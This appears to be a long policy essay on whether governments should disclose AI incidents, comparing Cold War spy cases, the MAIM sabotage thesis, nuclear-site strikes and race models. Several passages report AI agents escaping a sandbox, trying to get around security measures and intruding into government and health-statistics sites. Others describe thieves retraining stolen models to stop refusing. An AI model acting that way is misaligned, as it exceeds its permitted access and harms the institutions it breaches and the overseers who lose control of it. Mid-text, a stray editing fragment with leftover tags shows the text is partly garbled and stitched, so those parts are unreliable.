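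Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article on the British government's history blog, he worked on the British bomb project from 1941, on the Manhattan Project from 1943 and at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre, from 1947. *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by Britain's domestic security service, MI5, describes how investigators narrowed the search for a spy code-named REST to Fuchs and his fellow physicist Rudolf Peierls, and had settled on Fuchs by 1949. From July that year they read his letters and listened to his phone calls but found nothing incriminating, possibly because he had already stopped passing on information. In his confession, which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says he last did so in February or March 1949.

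MI5 couldn't show a court the decrypts, so it set out to make Fuchs confess. He dictated a statement to the interrogator William Skardon on 27 January 1950, and on 1 March a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The confession let Britain convict him in public without revealing why it had suspected him.

The secrecy left prosecutors with less evidence to use in court. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a US Department of Energy history, notes that the government never prosecuted Theodore Hall, another atomic spy, because it had too little evidence apart from the decrypts. Hatch concedes that much of the evidence at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who also appeared in the messages, seemed sketchy, and people still argue about the case.

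Moscow had known about Venona almost from the start. Kim Philby, the British liaison officer with US intelligence, was a Soviet agent, and so, it seems, was William Weisband, a linguist who worked for the Army codebreakers. The Soviets couldn't take back old telegrams, and Hatch thinks they probably didn't know how many the Americans had read, so secrecy still had some use. But the United States kept Venona secret until 1995, 15 years after closing it, and for most of that time the people who didn't know about it were mainly the American and British public.

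Venona shows that governments will go to great lengths to hide how they know about a theft, but the governments involved did not hide the theft itself, which became front-page news when Fuchs went on trial. Britain could not have kept the news from the United States, its most important partner, because the decrypts were American. Britain still feared alarming the United States, and it brought in much more intrusive vetting for atomic workers partly to prove to Washington that it took security seriously.

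### The Farewell affair

In the Farewell affair, the United States learned of Soviet technology thefts, hid that knowledge from Moscow, and used it to deceive the Soviets. Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB colonel who evaluated the technology that Soviet spies collected in the West. In 1981 he began passing documents to the DST, the French counterintelligence service, which gave him the code name Farewell. Weiss's *Duping the Soviets*, an insider's account in a CIA journal, says that the documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology-collecting arm, and showed that Line X had obtained between two thirds and three quarters of what Moscow had asked for.

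President Mitterrand of France quickly informed President Reagan, in private, at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the CIA soon had the documents. Washington could have expelled the Soviet officers at once, but in January 1982 Gus Weiss, then on the National Security Council staff, suggested to CIA Director William Casey that the United States supply altered versions of the goods on the KGB's shopping list, which would look genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss argued that the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because Moscow would then distrust everything Line X had collected. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, writes that Casey concealed the operation from Congress, from Reagan's chief of staff and from everyone at the State Department except the secretary.

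Vetrov, the source, stopped coming to meetings in February 1982 after stabbing a KGB colleague to death. By Oleson's account he later gave himself away in a careless letter to his wife, and the Soviets executed him in January 1983. Casey sent his deputy to warn NATO governments about Line X, which led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger published a paper on Soviet technology theft in the autumn of 1983, Vetrov was already dead and the West had less to lose by disclosing what it knew.

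Accounts of the damage done by the altered goods are much less reliable than the evidence that the operation took place. Weiss, who proposed the scheme, writes that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, but he gives no figures. He also claims that nobody ever detected the scheme, whereas Oleson reports that the Soviets gradually realised they had been stealing bad technology.

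The most famous claim is also the most doubtful. Thomas Reed, a former official in Reagan's White House, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had planted software in a Siberian gas pipeline, which raised the pressure until the pipeline exploded in 1982. He called it the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion. The National Security Archive, a US group that collects declassified documents, tells the story in *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), but acknowledges relying mostly on Reed because it had found no government records of the blast. Oleson quotes the scholar Thomas Rid, who considers the evidence too thin to count this as a proven case of software sabotage.

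In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the region, blames the blast on bad construction. He describes a pipe without proper weights that rose out of a marsh on a warm April day, snapped in the cold that night and set fire to a second pipe beside it. Workers repaired both within a day, he says, and neither carried gas to Western Europe. A KGB officer has an obvious reason to deny that the CIA fooled his service, but his account is specific and Reed's lacks supporting documents.

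France's experience also suggests why a state might hesitate to share such a discovery. Oleson, relying on a documentary, writes that the French thought the American operation reckless and blamed the CIA for exposing their source, Vetrov. By Oleson's own account of the arrest, the CIA did not expose him, but France had still lost control over how others used its secret.

### Why a copied model leaves less time for secrecy

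The Soviet Union still had to build a bomb from the knowledge Fuchs gave it, and Soviet engineers had to copy or install what Line X acquired. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough suitable chips and the software to run the model. RAND warned in 2024 that whoever takes the weights can use a developer's most valuable work for their own purposes. Attacks on third states could begin within days of the theft, while the government that detected it was still deciding whether to reveal a source.

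The developer can't take back the stolen copy or switch it off. When a customer misuses a model on the company's own servers, staff can see the requests and close the account, but they can't see what a thief asks of a copy running on the thief's machines. The thief can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Catching the spy or closing the route into the network therefore prevents another theft but doesn't stop the thief from using the copy already taken.

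A stolen model does lose value as newer ones appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If this rate continued, the share of the original computing power that a developer would need to match the stolen model after *t* months would be

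2^(−*t*/8).

After 18 months, roughly the time between Mitterrand's talk with Reagan and Vetrov's execution, the share would be about 21%. After four years, the time between the first Venona decrypts and Fuchs's conviction, it would be less than 2%. The rate is a past average and describes the cost of training a model, not the harm the model can do. An old model can still break into a network that nobody has updated. But the calculation suggests that a secret about one model is unlikely to be worth keeping for as long as the secrets of the Cold War.

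The reasons for silence weaken at different speeds. Feeding the thief false material can't spoil a good copy it already has, although it might spoil its attempt to steal the next model. The thief can also test a planted model much faster than the Soviets could test a turbine, so the hidden defect would have to appear only in rare conditions. Watching the intruder's activity in the developer's network yields less once the copying is over, because the important events then happen elsewhere. Hiding a copy's existence serves little purpose once anyone can download an equally good model. A government's need to protect a human source or a code it has broken can last much longer, because either can stay useful long after the stolen model is obsolete. The government may therefore spend decades hiding how it knew about the theft.

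Other states are in most danger soon after a theft, when few other models have the same abilities and defenders haven't prepared for them. Gomez and colleagues argue that an incident should trigger an alert before any confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and its effects. The theft of a dangerous model could easily meet all three conditions. MI5 took six months to get from its first telephone taps to Fuchs's confession. A government that took as long to find evidence it could safely reveal would leave other states exposed for most of the period when a warning could help them.

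### Public accusations: distillation in September 2026

Governments do sometimes publicly accuse others of technology theft. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of the other model's abilities without taking its weights. RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the campaigns had been going on since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used networks of fraudulent accounts, bulk automated questions and inputs designed to make the models reveal their hidden reasoning.

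The agencies listed the models that each company had targeted and explained how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Rozen and Vicens report in the Reuters article *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* that the agencies also said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

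China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique commonly used worldwide and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson accused the United States of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also complained that the United States was using its security agencies to interfere in ordinary business to benefit private companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

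The two governments disagree partly about facts and partly about whether the practice is wrong. China's general defence of distillation doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts. But the claim that Beijing probably knew is harder for outsiders to check than the claims about the companies, whose requests should have left records on American servers.

Distillation is easier to disclose than weight theft, partly because a company can find suspicious accounts in its own logs, so an accusation needn't expose an agent or a broken code. Being accused also came as little surprise to the distillers, who already knew that somebody was watching them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, earlier in the year, and the White House made a similar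 accusation in April.

A public warning about distillation can also stop some of it, because the campaigns depend on continued access to American models. The agencies advised developers to check customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and give suspected distillers a less capable model, though they admitted that this could affect honest customers. Supplying a weaker model resembles the Farewell operation, except that the agencies announced it. It may still work, for the reason Weiss gave Casey. A distiller that has read the advice can no longer be sure that it is copying the best model.

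Disclosing a theft of weights is also more embarrassing than disclosing distillation, because it shows that the company failed to guard its most valuable property, whereas distillation happens through the company's ordinary service. Accusing a foreign government of the theft would also be more serious than accusing companies of distillation, whose legality is disputed.

text's absence of any, so none needs fixing.
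</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The September advisory is therefore poor evidence that Washington would reveal a theft of weights, and it doesn't show whether one has happened. But a public accusation needn't end diplomacy. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 20 September, less than two weeks after the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had established a dialogue on AI and that Washington had proposed the incident channel. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected the two countries to leave distillation for later meetings.

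Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that such a channel requires only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable, not strategic trust. That may be enough for reporting an escaped agent, which neither side wants on its networks. It is less likely to be enough for reporting stolen weights if Washington suspects Beijing, because Washington would be notifying the suspected thief.

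## Whether admitting an accident invites sabotage or a preventive strike

A government may also keep an AI accident secret because it fears that a rival will respond by attacking the project. The rival could sabotage the project through covert or deniable damage, such as a cyberattack on a data centre. It could also launch a preventive strike, which is meant to stop a country from gaining a dangerous capability later, not to meet an imminent attack. If the fear is well founded, this risk could outweigh every other drawback of admitting the accident.

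### From an admission to an attack

If a rival takes an AI agent's escape as evidence of a powerful, poorly controlled project, it may also guess that the project will be unusually easy to attack for the next few days or weeks. The developer is rebuilding parts of its network, and its security staff are busy and could mistake a foreign hacker's traces for the agent's. OpenAI's clean-up after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, lasted at least nine days.

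The rival's leaders would then have to decide that the project endangers their country, that an attack would reduce the danger, and that they could tolerate the consequences. They might instead be pleased that a competitor has lost time, or use the same weakness to copy the model's weights, which would help them catch up and might provoke less anger than wrecking machines. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to.

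### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research group; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that sabotage by rivals will deter or stop any state that seeks AI dominance, a thesis it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

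The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly develop weapons that no other could match, and might even get around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Those rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, so they would try to disable the AI project before it succeeded. They would watch most closely for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next, because a lead of a few months could then grow very large.

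Hendrycks and his co-authors treat a rival's loss of control as a ground for sabotage in its own right. They write, "If the rival state loses control, survival is threatened," and say the same of a rival that keeps control of a powerful AI. If they are right, a government that admits an escape can't protect itself by explaining that it meant no harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the thesis, that even friendly states would have good reason to worry about a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

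But the paper's argument is about a system powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were nowhere near that powerful. A rival that took the argument seriously would attack after such an incident only if it saw it as evidence of how the developer would handle much stronger systems.

The possible attacks range from quietly degrading a training run to physically destroying equipment. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by one of the thesis's critics, arranges them by severity:

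- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- repeated assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across a continent.

Delaney thinks each step down this list is much less likely than the one before. He also gives rough probabilities for the case in which the United States tries to build superintelligence alone. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70%, the chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that Washington would then back down at 60%. Multiplied together, the first two imply a chance of about 42% that China would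 attack effectively, and all three imply a chance of about 25% that Washington would also back down. These are one researcher's guesses about a race, and he doesn't estimate how much an admitted accident would change them.

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the resemblance is limited. Under MAIM, a state attacks because it fears what a rival is about to do, rather than in response to an attack as in a nuclear stalemate. News that makes a rival more or less afraid could therefore strongly affect whether it attacks.

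### When sabotage would pay

Suppose that a rival sees a chance *r* that an AI project will cause it damage *D*, either because the owner loses control or because the owner succeeds and dominates everyone else. Sabotage would prevent the damage with probability *s* and would cost the rival *K*, which includes the risk of retaliation. Sabotage pays if

*s* × *r* × *D* > *K*.

With illustrative values of *s* = 0.4, *D* = 100 and *K* = 4, the rival attacks if *r* is higher than 4 ÷ (0.4 × 100), or 0.10.

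| What the rival hears | *s* | *r* | *s* × *r* × *D* | *K* | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | Holds back |
| An accident has happened | 0.4 | 0.15 | 6 | 4 | Attacks |
| An accident has happened, and the owner has credibly paused the project | 0.4 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 4 | Holds back |
| The same, with details that show where the project runs | 0.6 | 0.08 | 4.8 | 4 | Attacks |

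An admission alone can thus prompt a rival to attack when it would otherwise have held back, and a pause can undo this effect. In the last row, the warning includes network addresses that lead an attacker to the project, which cancels the benefit of the pause.

A missile strike could bring the rival far greater losses than a deniable cyberattack. If *K* were 50, even an attack certain to succeed wouldn't be worthwhile at *r* = 0.15, because the rival would gain only 15.

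The pause has to be credible, which is difficult. When OpenAI halted work on its research model after the July break-in, a foreign intelligence service would have had little evidence of this beyond the company's word. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to check such claims, including devices that verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They describe this work as early but promising.

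The chance of success, *s*, also depends on where the dangerous system is. If copies have spread to computers in other countries, destroying the original data centre won't remove them, and it may harm the people and destroy the records needed to find them. If the developer has shut down every copy, an attack can only prevent a future accident. Sabotage makes most sense while a dangerous system is still running in one or two known places. A government is therefore less likely to provoke an attack if it contains an accident before giving a full account, although an earlier warning would help other states more.

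If the rival's spies have reported the accident, the rival has already raised its estimate of *r*. A frank account of the accident, together with a credible pause, may lower that estimate.

### Objections to MAIM

Critics have disputed the thesis since it appeared. Most of their objections suggest that an attack is unlikely, which should reassure a government considering admitting an accident. But some of these objections are less reassuring once an admission gives the rival information it would otherwise lack.

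A rival may not be able to tell when a project has become dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, point out that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state can advance in small steps, none of which looks worth a war, and it may be able to hide its data centres. Jason Ross Arnold, in his AI Frontiers commentary on how well states can observe each other's progress, describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage it, thinking China is surging ahead. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing while China takes the lead. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are building frontier models, often at several sites. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening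 of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise a rival's critical threshold in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and would push states to attack too early even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid.

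Arnold's objection is only partly reassuring to a government deciding whether to admit an accident, because the admission would give a rival some of the evidence it lacked. Leaders who would hesitate to start a conflict over a spy's report might find an admission by the other government more convincing. But a rival that has picked up only fragments of information could mistake a contained accident for a breakthrough, and a fuller account could correct that mistake. Arnold's worry is therefore a reason to disclose in some cases and to stay silent in others.

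Other critics doubt that sabotage would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) set out some of these doubts in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the original paper. Mazarr restates the commentary's argument in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The state that is ahead might also reach superintelligence before the attack came, and could then prevent it. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers can rebuild data centres, move a training run elsewhere or spread it across many sites.

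In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the industry's present weaknesses. Frontier models need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that a company can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a competitor could spend on research. Hendrycks and Khoja also say sabotage can be useful without ending a project, because it may slow the project or push it towards less risky methods.

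Both sides mostly discuss stopping a whole country's progress in AI, which is a much larger task than disrupting the single project named in an admission. Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets therefore has less force after an accident. A country can reduce its exposure by spreading out and protecting its AI infrastructure, which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* as a way to discourage AI-fuelled conflict. This would lower *s* and so make it safer to be honest about accidents, but it takes years to build, so it would have to be in place before an accident.

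The danger of escalation is probably the best reason to expect restraint. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Firing a missile at an American data centre would be even more dangerous, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr fears that MAIM would commit both countries to threatening war over ambiguous events. The RAND commentary warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold argues that if each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

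Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would have these motives anyway and that MAIM is a way to manage them. Small acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed a line and leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened. They also reject the RAND commentary's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state that bids for total dominance as the aggressor and the others as defending themselves.

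That reply is more convincing for hacking than for missiles. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are a normal part of relations between states, whereas bombing a rival's civilian AI project is not. A deniable attack also carries less risk of retaliation. A government that admits an accident therefore has more reason to fear covert interference with its developers' networks than bombing. It already faces some of that interference, and an admission may increase it or change its aim from theft to damage.

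The critics disagree about what the United States should do instead, and their proposals would have opposite effects on disclosure. Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy of promising massive retaliation, hardening data centres and deliberately obscuring from rivals how far American AI has advanced. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. A government that followed this strategy would have a strong reason to hide an accident. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he concedes there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. If both governments believed the promises, either could admit an accident with less fear of attack.

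### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Nobody is publicly known to have attacked a foreign AI project because of an accident, so the best historical evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

In April 1979 an explosion in France wrecked parts intended for Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Many people attribute the explosion to Israeli sabotage. Iran bombed the site in September 1980, early in its war with Iraq, but did little damage. Iraq had not admitted an accident when Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Israel's government said that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. It also wanted to act before the reactor contained enough radioactive material for an attack to contaminate the city.

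Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by attacking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel said that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon, which Iran denied wanting. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, and on 12 June the agency's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations. No admitted accident set off the attack. One of the programme's most famous breakdowns was caused by sabotage around 2010, when the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at Natanz while making their failure look like a technical fault. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

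In each case the attacker feared a capability that the target might soon have, and in 1981 it also feared that waiting would make an attack harder. Secrecy did not always protect the target. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert after identifying it as a reactor that Syria had kept secret.

These cases can't show how often an admitted accident leads to an attack, because they include only programmes that someone attacked. No state attacked a Soviet nuclear site after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, but the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the accident gave nobody a reason to expect a new weapon.

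An AI accident could be more provocative than a nuclear one. An explosion usually sets a nuclear programme back, while an escaped AI system may show that a project is further ahead than rivals thought. Admitting a capability surprise would come closest to the circumstances of Osirak. A government that reported an unexpected capability and said it would have a working system within months would tell its rival both what to fear and how little time remained.

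None of the countries bombed in these cases had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first atomic test in 1964 and decided against it. Attacking a rival that already has nuclear weapons is much riskier, so a strike between the two leading AI powers is probably less likely than the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran suggest. Those strikes may be a better guide to the danger for a smaller country with an advanced AI project and no powerful protector.

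In October 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. The attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can reach data centres and that such buildings are hard to defend, but the two countries were already at war, and neither was responding to an AI accident.

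### How states responded to the incidents of 2026

The AI incidents that companies made public in 2026 affected several governments. Business Standard's *When AI agents go rogue* reports that OpenAI alerted dozens of institutions, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Education Department. Most of the agents were looking for public information, but some tried to get around security measures, and information from the Securities and Exchange Commission ended up on another website.

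Australia had the most serious complaint, over the June intrusion into its health-statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained by telephone to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Channel 4 News reported. According to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), his government wants a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. It hopes to introduce the law before the end of the year. A parliamentary inquiry also arranged to question an OpenAI executive. OpenAI apologised and offered technical support, credits for cyber defence and a task force on reporting.

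Canada's response was milder. The AI research company Transluce reported that agents had tried and failed to break into a Canadian and an American government website. The agents used methods Transluce had earlier attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't confidently link these attempts to OpenAI. 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), a Hungarian news report that cites Reuters, says the Canadian government found no sign of a successful break-in and OpenAI gave Canadian officials a preliminary briefing.

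No government appears to have publicly answered any of these incidents with sanctions, sabotage or force. This evidence is thin, since a state that sabotaged OpenAI in response would try to keep it secret. Australia and Canada are also close allies of the United States and had little reason to treat a company's mistake as a threat from Washington. China is a better test because it is the United States' main rival. Reports of the July break-in were public, including the part played by a secret research model, and two months later China agreed with Washington to set up the incident channel. Beijing may have had other reasons to agree, and the agents had not threatened its survival, but the admission didn't prevent the two countries from cooperating.

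The companies also made these admissions themselves. Chinese officials might have been more suspicious if the US government had told them that a military system had escaped, because they would have been hearing about a weapon from the state that might use it.

### Demands for inspection, access or a halt

A worried government can make demands before it attacks, and in most cases it probably would. In the example above, an accident that raises *r* to 0.15 makes sabotage worth 6 at a cost of 4, a net gain of 2. If a demand for inspection had only a 0.3 chance of making the project safe but cost just 0.5, its net gain would be

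0.3 × 0.15 × 100 − 0.5 = 4.

With these invented numbers, the rival does better by asking than by attacking, even though asking is less likely to work. Attacking becomes more attractive if the owner refuses or there is no time to wait for an answer.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. The threat of sabotage could give them a reason to build those checks. If they are right, a government that admits an accident should expect its rivals to demand proof that it has fixed the problem, and to at least hint at sabotage if it doesn't provide it.

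Friendly governments may get access by agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, so an ally's request to examine a model after an accident would be nothing new. A rival's inspectors are harder to accept, because they would need to see enough of the project to judge whether it was safe, and could learn how to build a better model of their own. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress differs little from stealing the secrets behind it, and inspection raises a similar problem. A government that doesn't expect an attack might therefore still hide an accident to avoid demands for inspection.

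A demand for a halt could be more damaging. The RAND commentary argued that the threat of sabotage might not persuade a state to stop its AI programme, because giving the programme up is about as bad for it as losing it to an attack. That is true of a permanent halt but much less so of a temporary one after an accident, when the developer may want to stop anyway to find out what went wrong. The government can then offer a pause before anyone demands it. One request for a halt in 2026 came from within the United States. ASPI reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop the development of ChatGPT, citing the Hugging Face incident among others.

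Inspection doesn't always reassure a rival. Iraq had accepted international inspections of Osirak, and inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared nuclear sites when Israel attacked in 2025. Israel didn't trust inspections to prevent either country from building a bomb later. An AI project would be harder to inspect than a reactor. A developer can show an inspector that a model is no longer running in one data centre, but proving that nobody is running a copy in another is much harder.

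## Whether admitting an incident costs a state its position in the AI race

A government that expects neither an attack nor a demand for inspection may still fear losing ground to competitors if it admits an accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leaders who believe this will see a month's delay as a danger to the country and will hesitate to tell a rival anything that might cause such a delay.

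A developer has to find and repair the flaw that caused an incident whether or not its government tells other states, unless the government is willing to risk a second accident. The AI race therefore gives the government a reason to stay silent only if admitting the incident would delay the developer further or help a competitor.

### Four routes to a lost lead

News of an accident can create pressure at home for a pause or stricter regulation. If repairs take two weeks but lawmakers impose a three-month halt, the admission causes about two and a half months of the delay, and the fault causes the rest. In practice the two delays are hard to separate, because a developer that nobody is watching may repair too little. OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026, one day before its agents escaped, although staff had already seen them breaking the rules. Some of the delay that publicity causes may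 therefore be time spent on work the developer should have done anyway. A country that stays silent and skips this work keeps its lead by accepting a higher risk of another accident. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related argument that lowering safety standards for the sake of the race may itself put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

Rivals may also speed up when they learn how advanced a project is, as the United States did after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Admitting an incident creates this risk, since a rival can't react to an accident it doesn't know about. The damage depends on how much faster the rival could go. American export controls limit China's supply of the most advanced chips, so an alarmed Chinese government could not simply order its developers to double their training. A rival might also see a chance to overtake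 while the other side is making repairs. But a rival that is already working as fast as it can gains the same ground from a two-week pause for repairs whether or not it knows about the pause.

A third possibility is that rivals learn from the failure. A competitor that learns how an agent escaped its sandbox can check its own for the same weakness and avoid losing time to a similar accident. This loss also comes from the admission, but it is probably small, because knowing how to contain a model is of limited help in building a better one. Helping a rival with safety can also be in a state's own interest. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. The leading state may also get something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the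 state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping to it.

Finally, foreign governments and companies may switch to other suppliers once they learn of the fault, so silence at least postpones losing them. The Los Angeles Times article describes Chinese models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. According to a headline from Constellation Research, a technology research firm, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, to defend itself against the July attack. That was probably not a reaction to OpenAI's admission, since Hugging Face was investigating the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible.

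Losing customers weakens a country's position only if the money and the users go abroad. A customer that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic reduces OpenAI's revenue but not the American lead. A government with one leading developer therefore has more to fear from lost customers than one with several.

### What race models imply about news of a rival

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which competitors can go faster by being less careful. These models help show when information about a rival makes a race more dangerous, but none includes a government deciding whether to report an accident.

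Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

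Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best given what the others do. For two teams, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters more (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

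In both rows, disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing. When they know everything, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster, while a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance. The pattern that more knowledge means more danger does not hold in the second row, where full information is safer than private information.

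This is a weak argument for secrecy if a government is worried about its lead, because the most capable team wins in all three situations. What the teams know about one another changes only how dangerous the race is. The model assumes that capabilities never change, so it can't show a trailing team catching up by using what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that competitors would need for any agreement to slow down.

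However, a later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can either reduce or increase risk. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. This exception helps reconcile the two papers, because in the older model even the smallest advantage guarantees victory.

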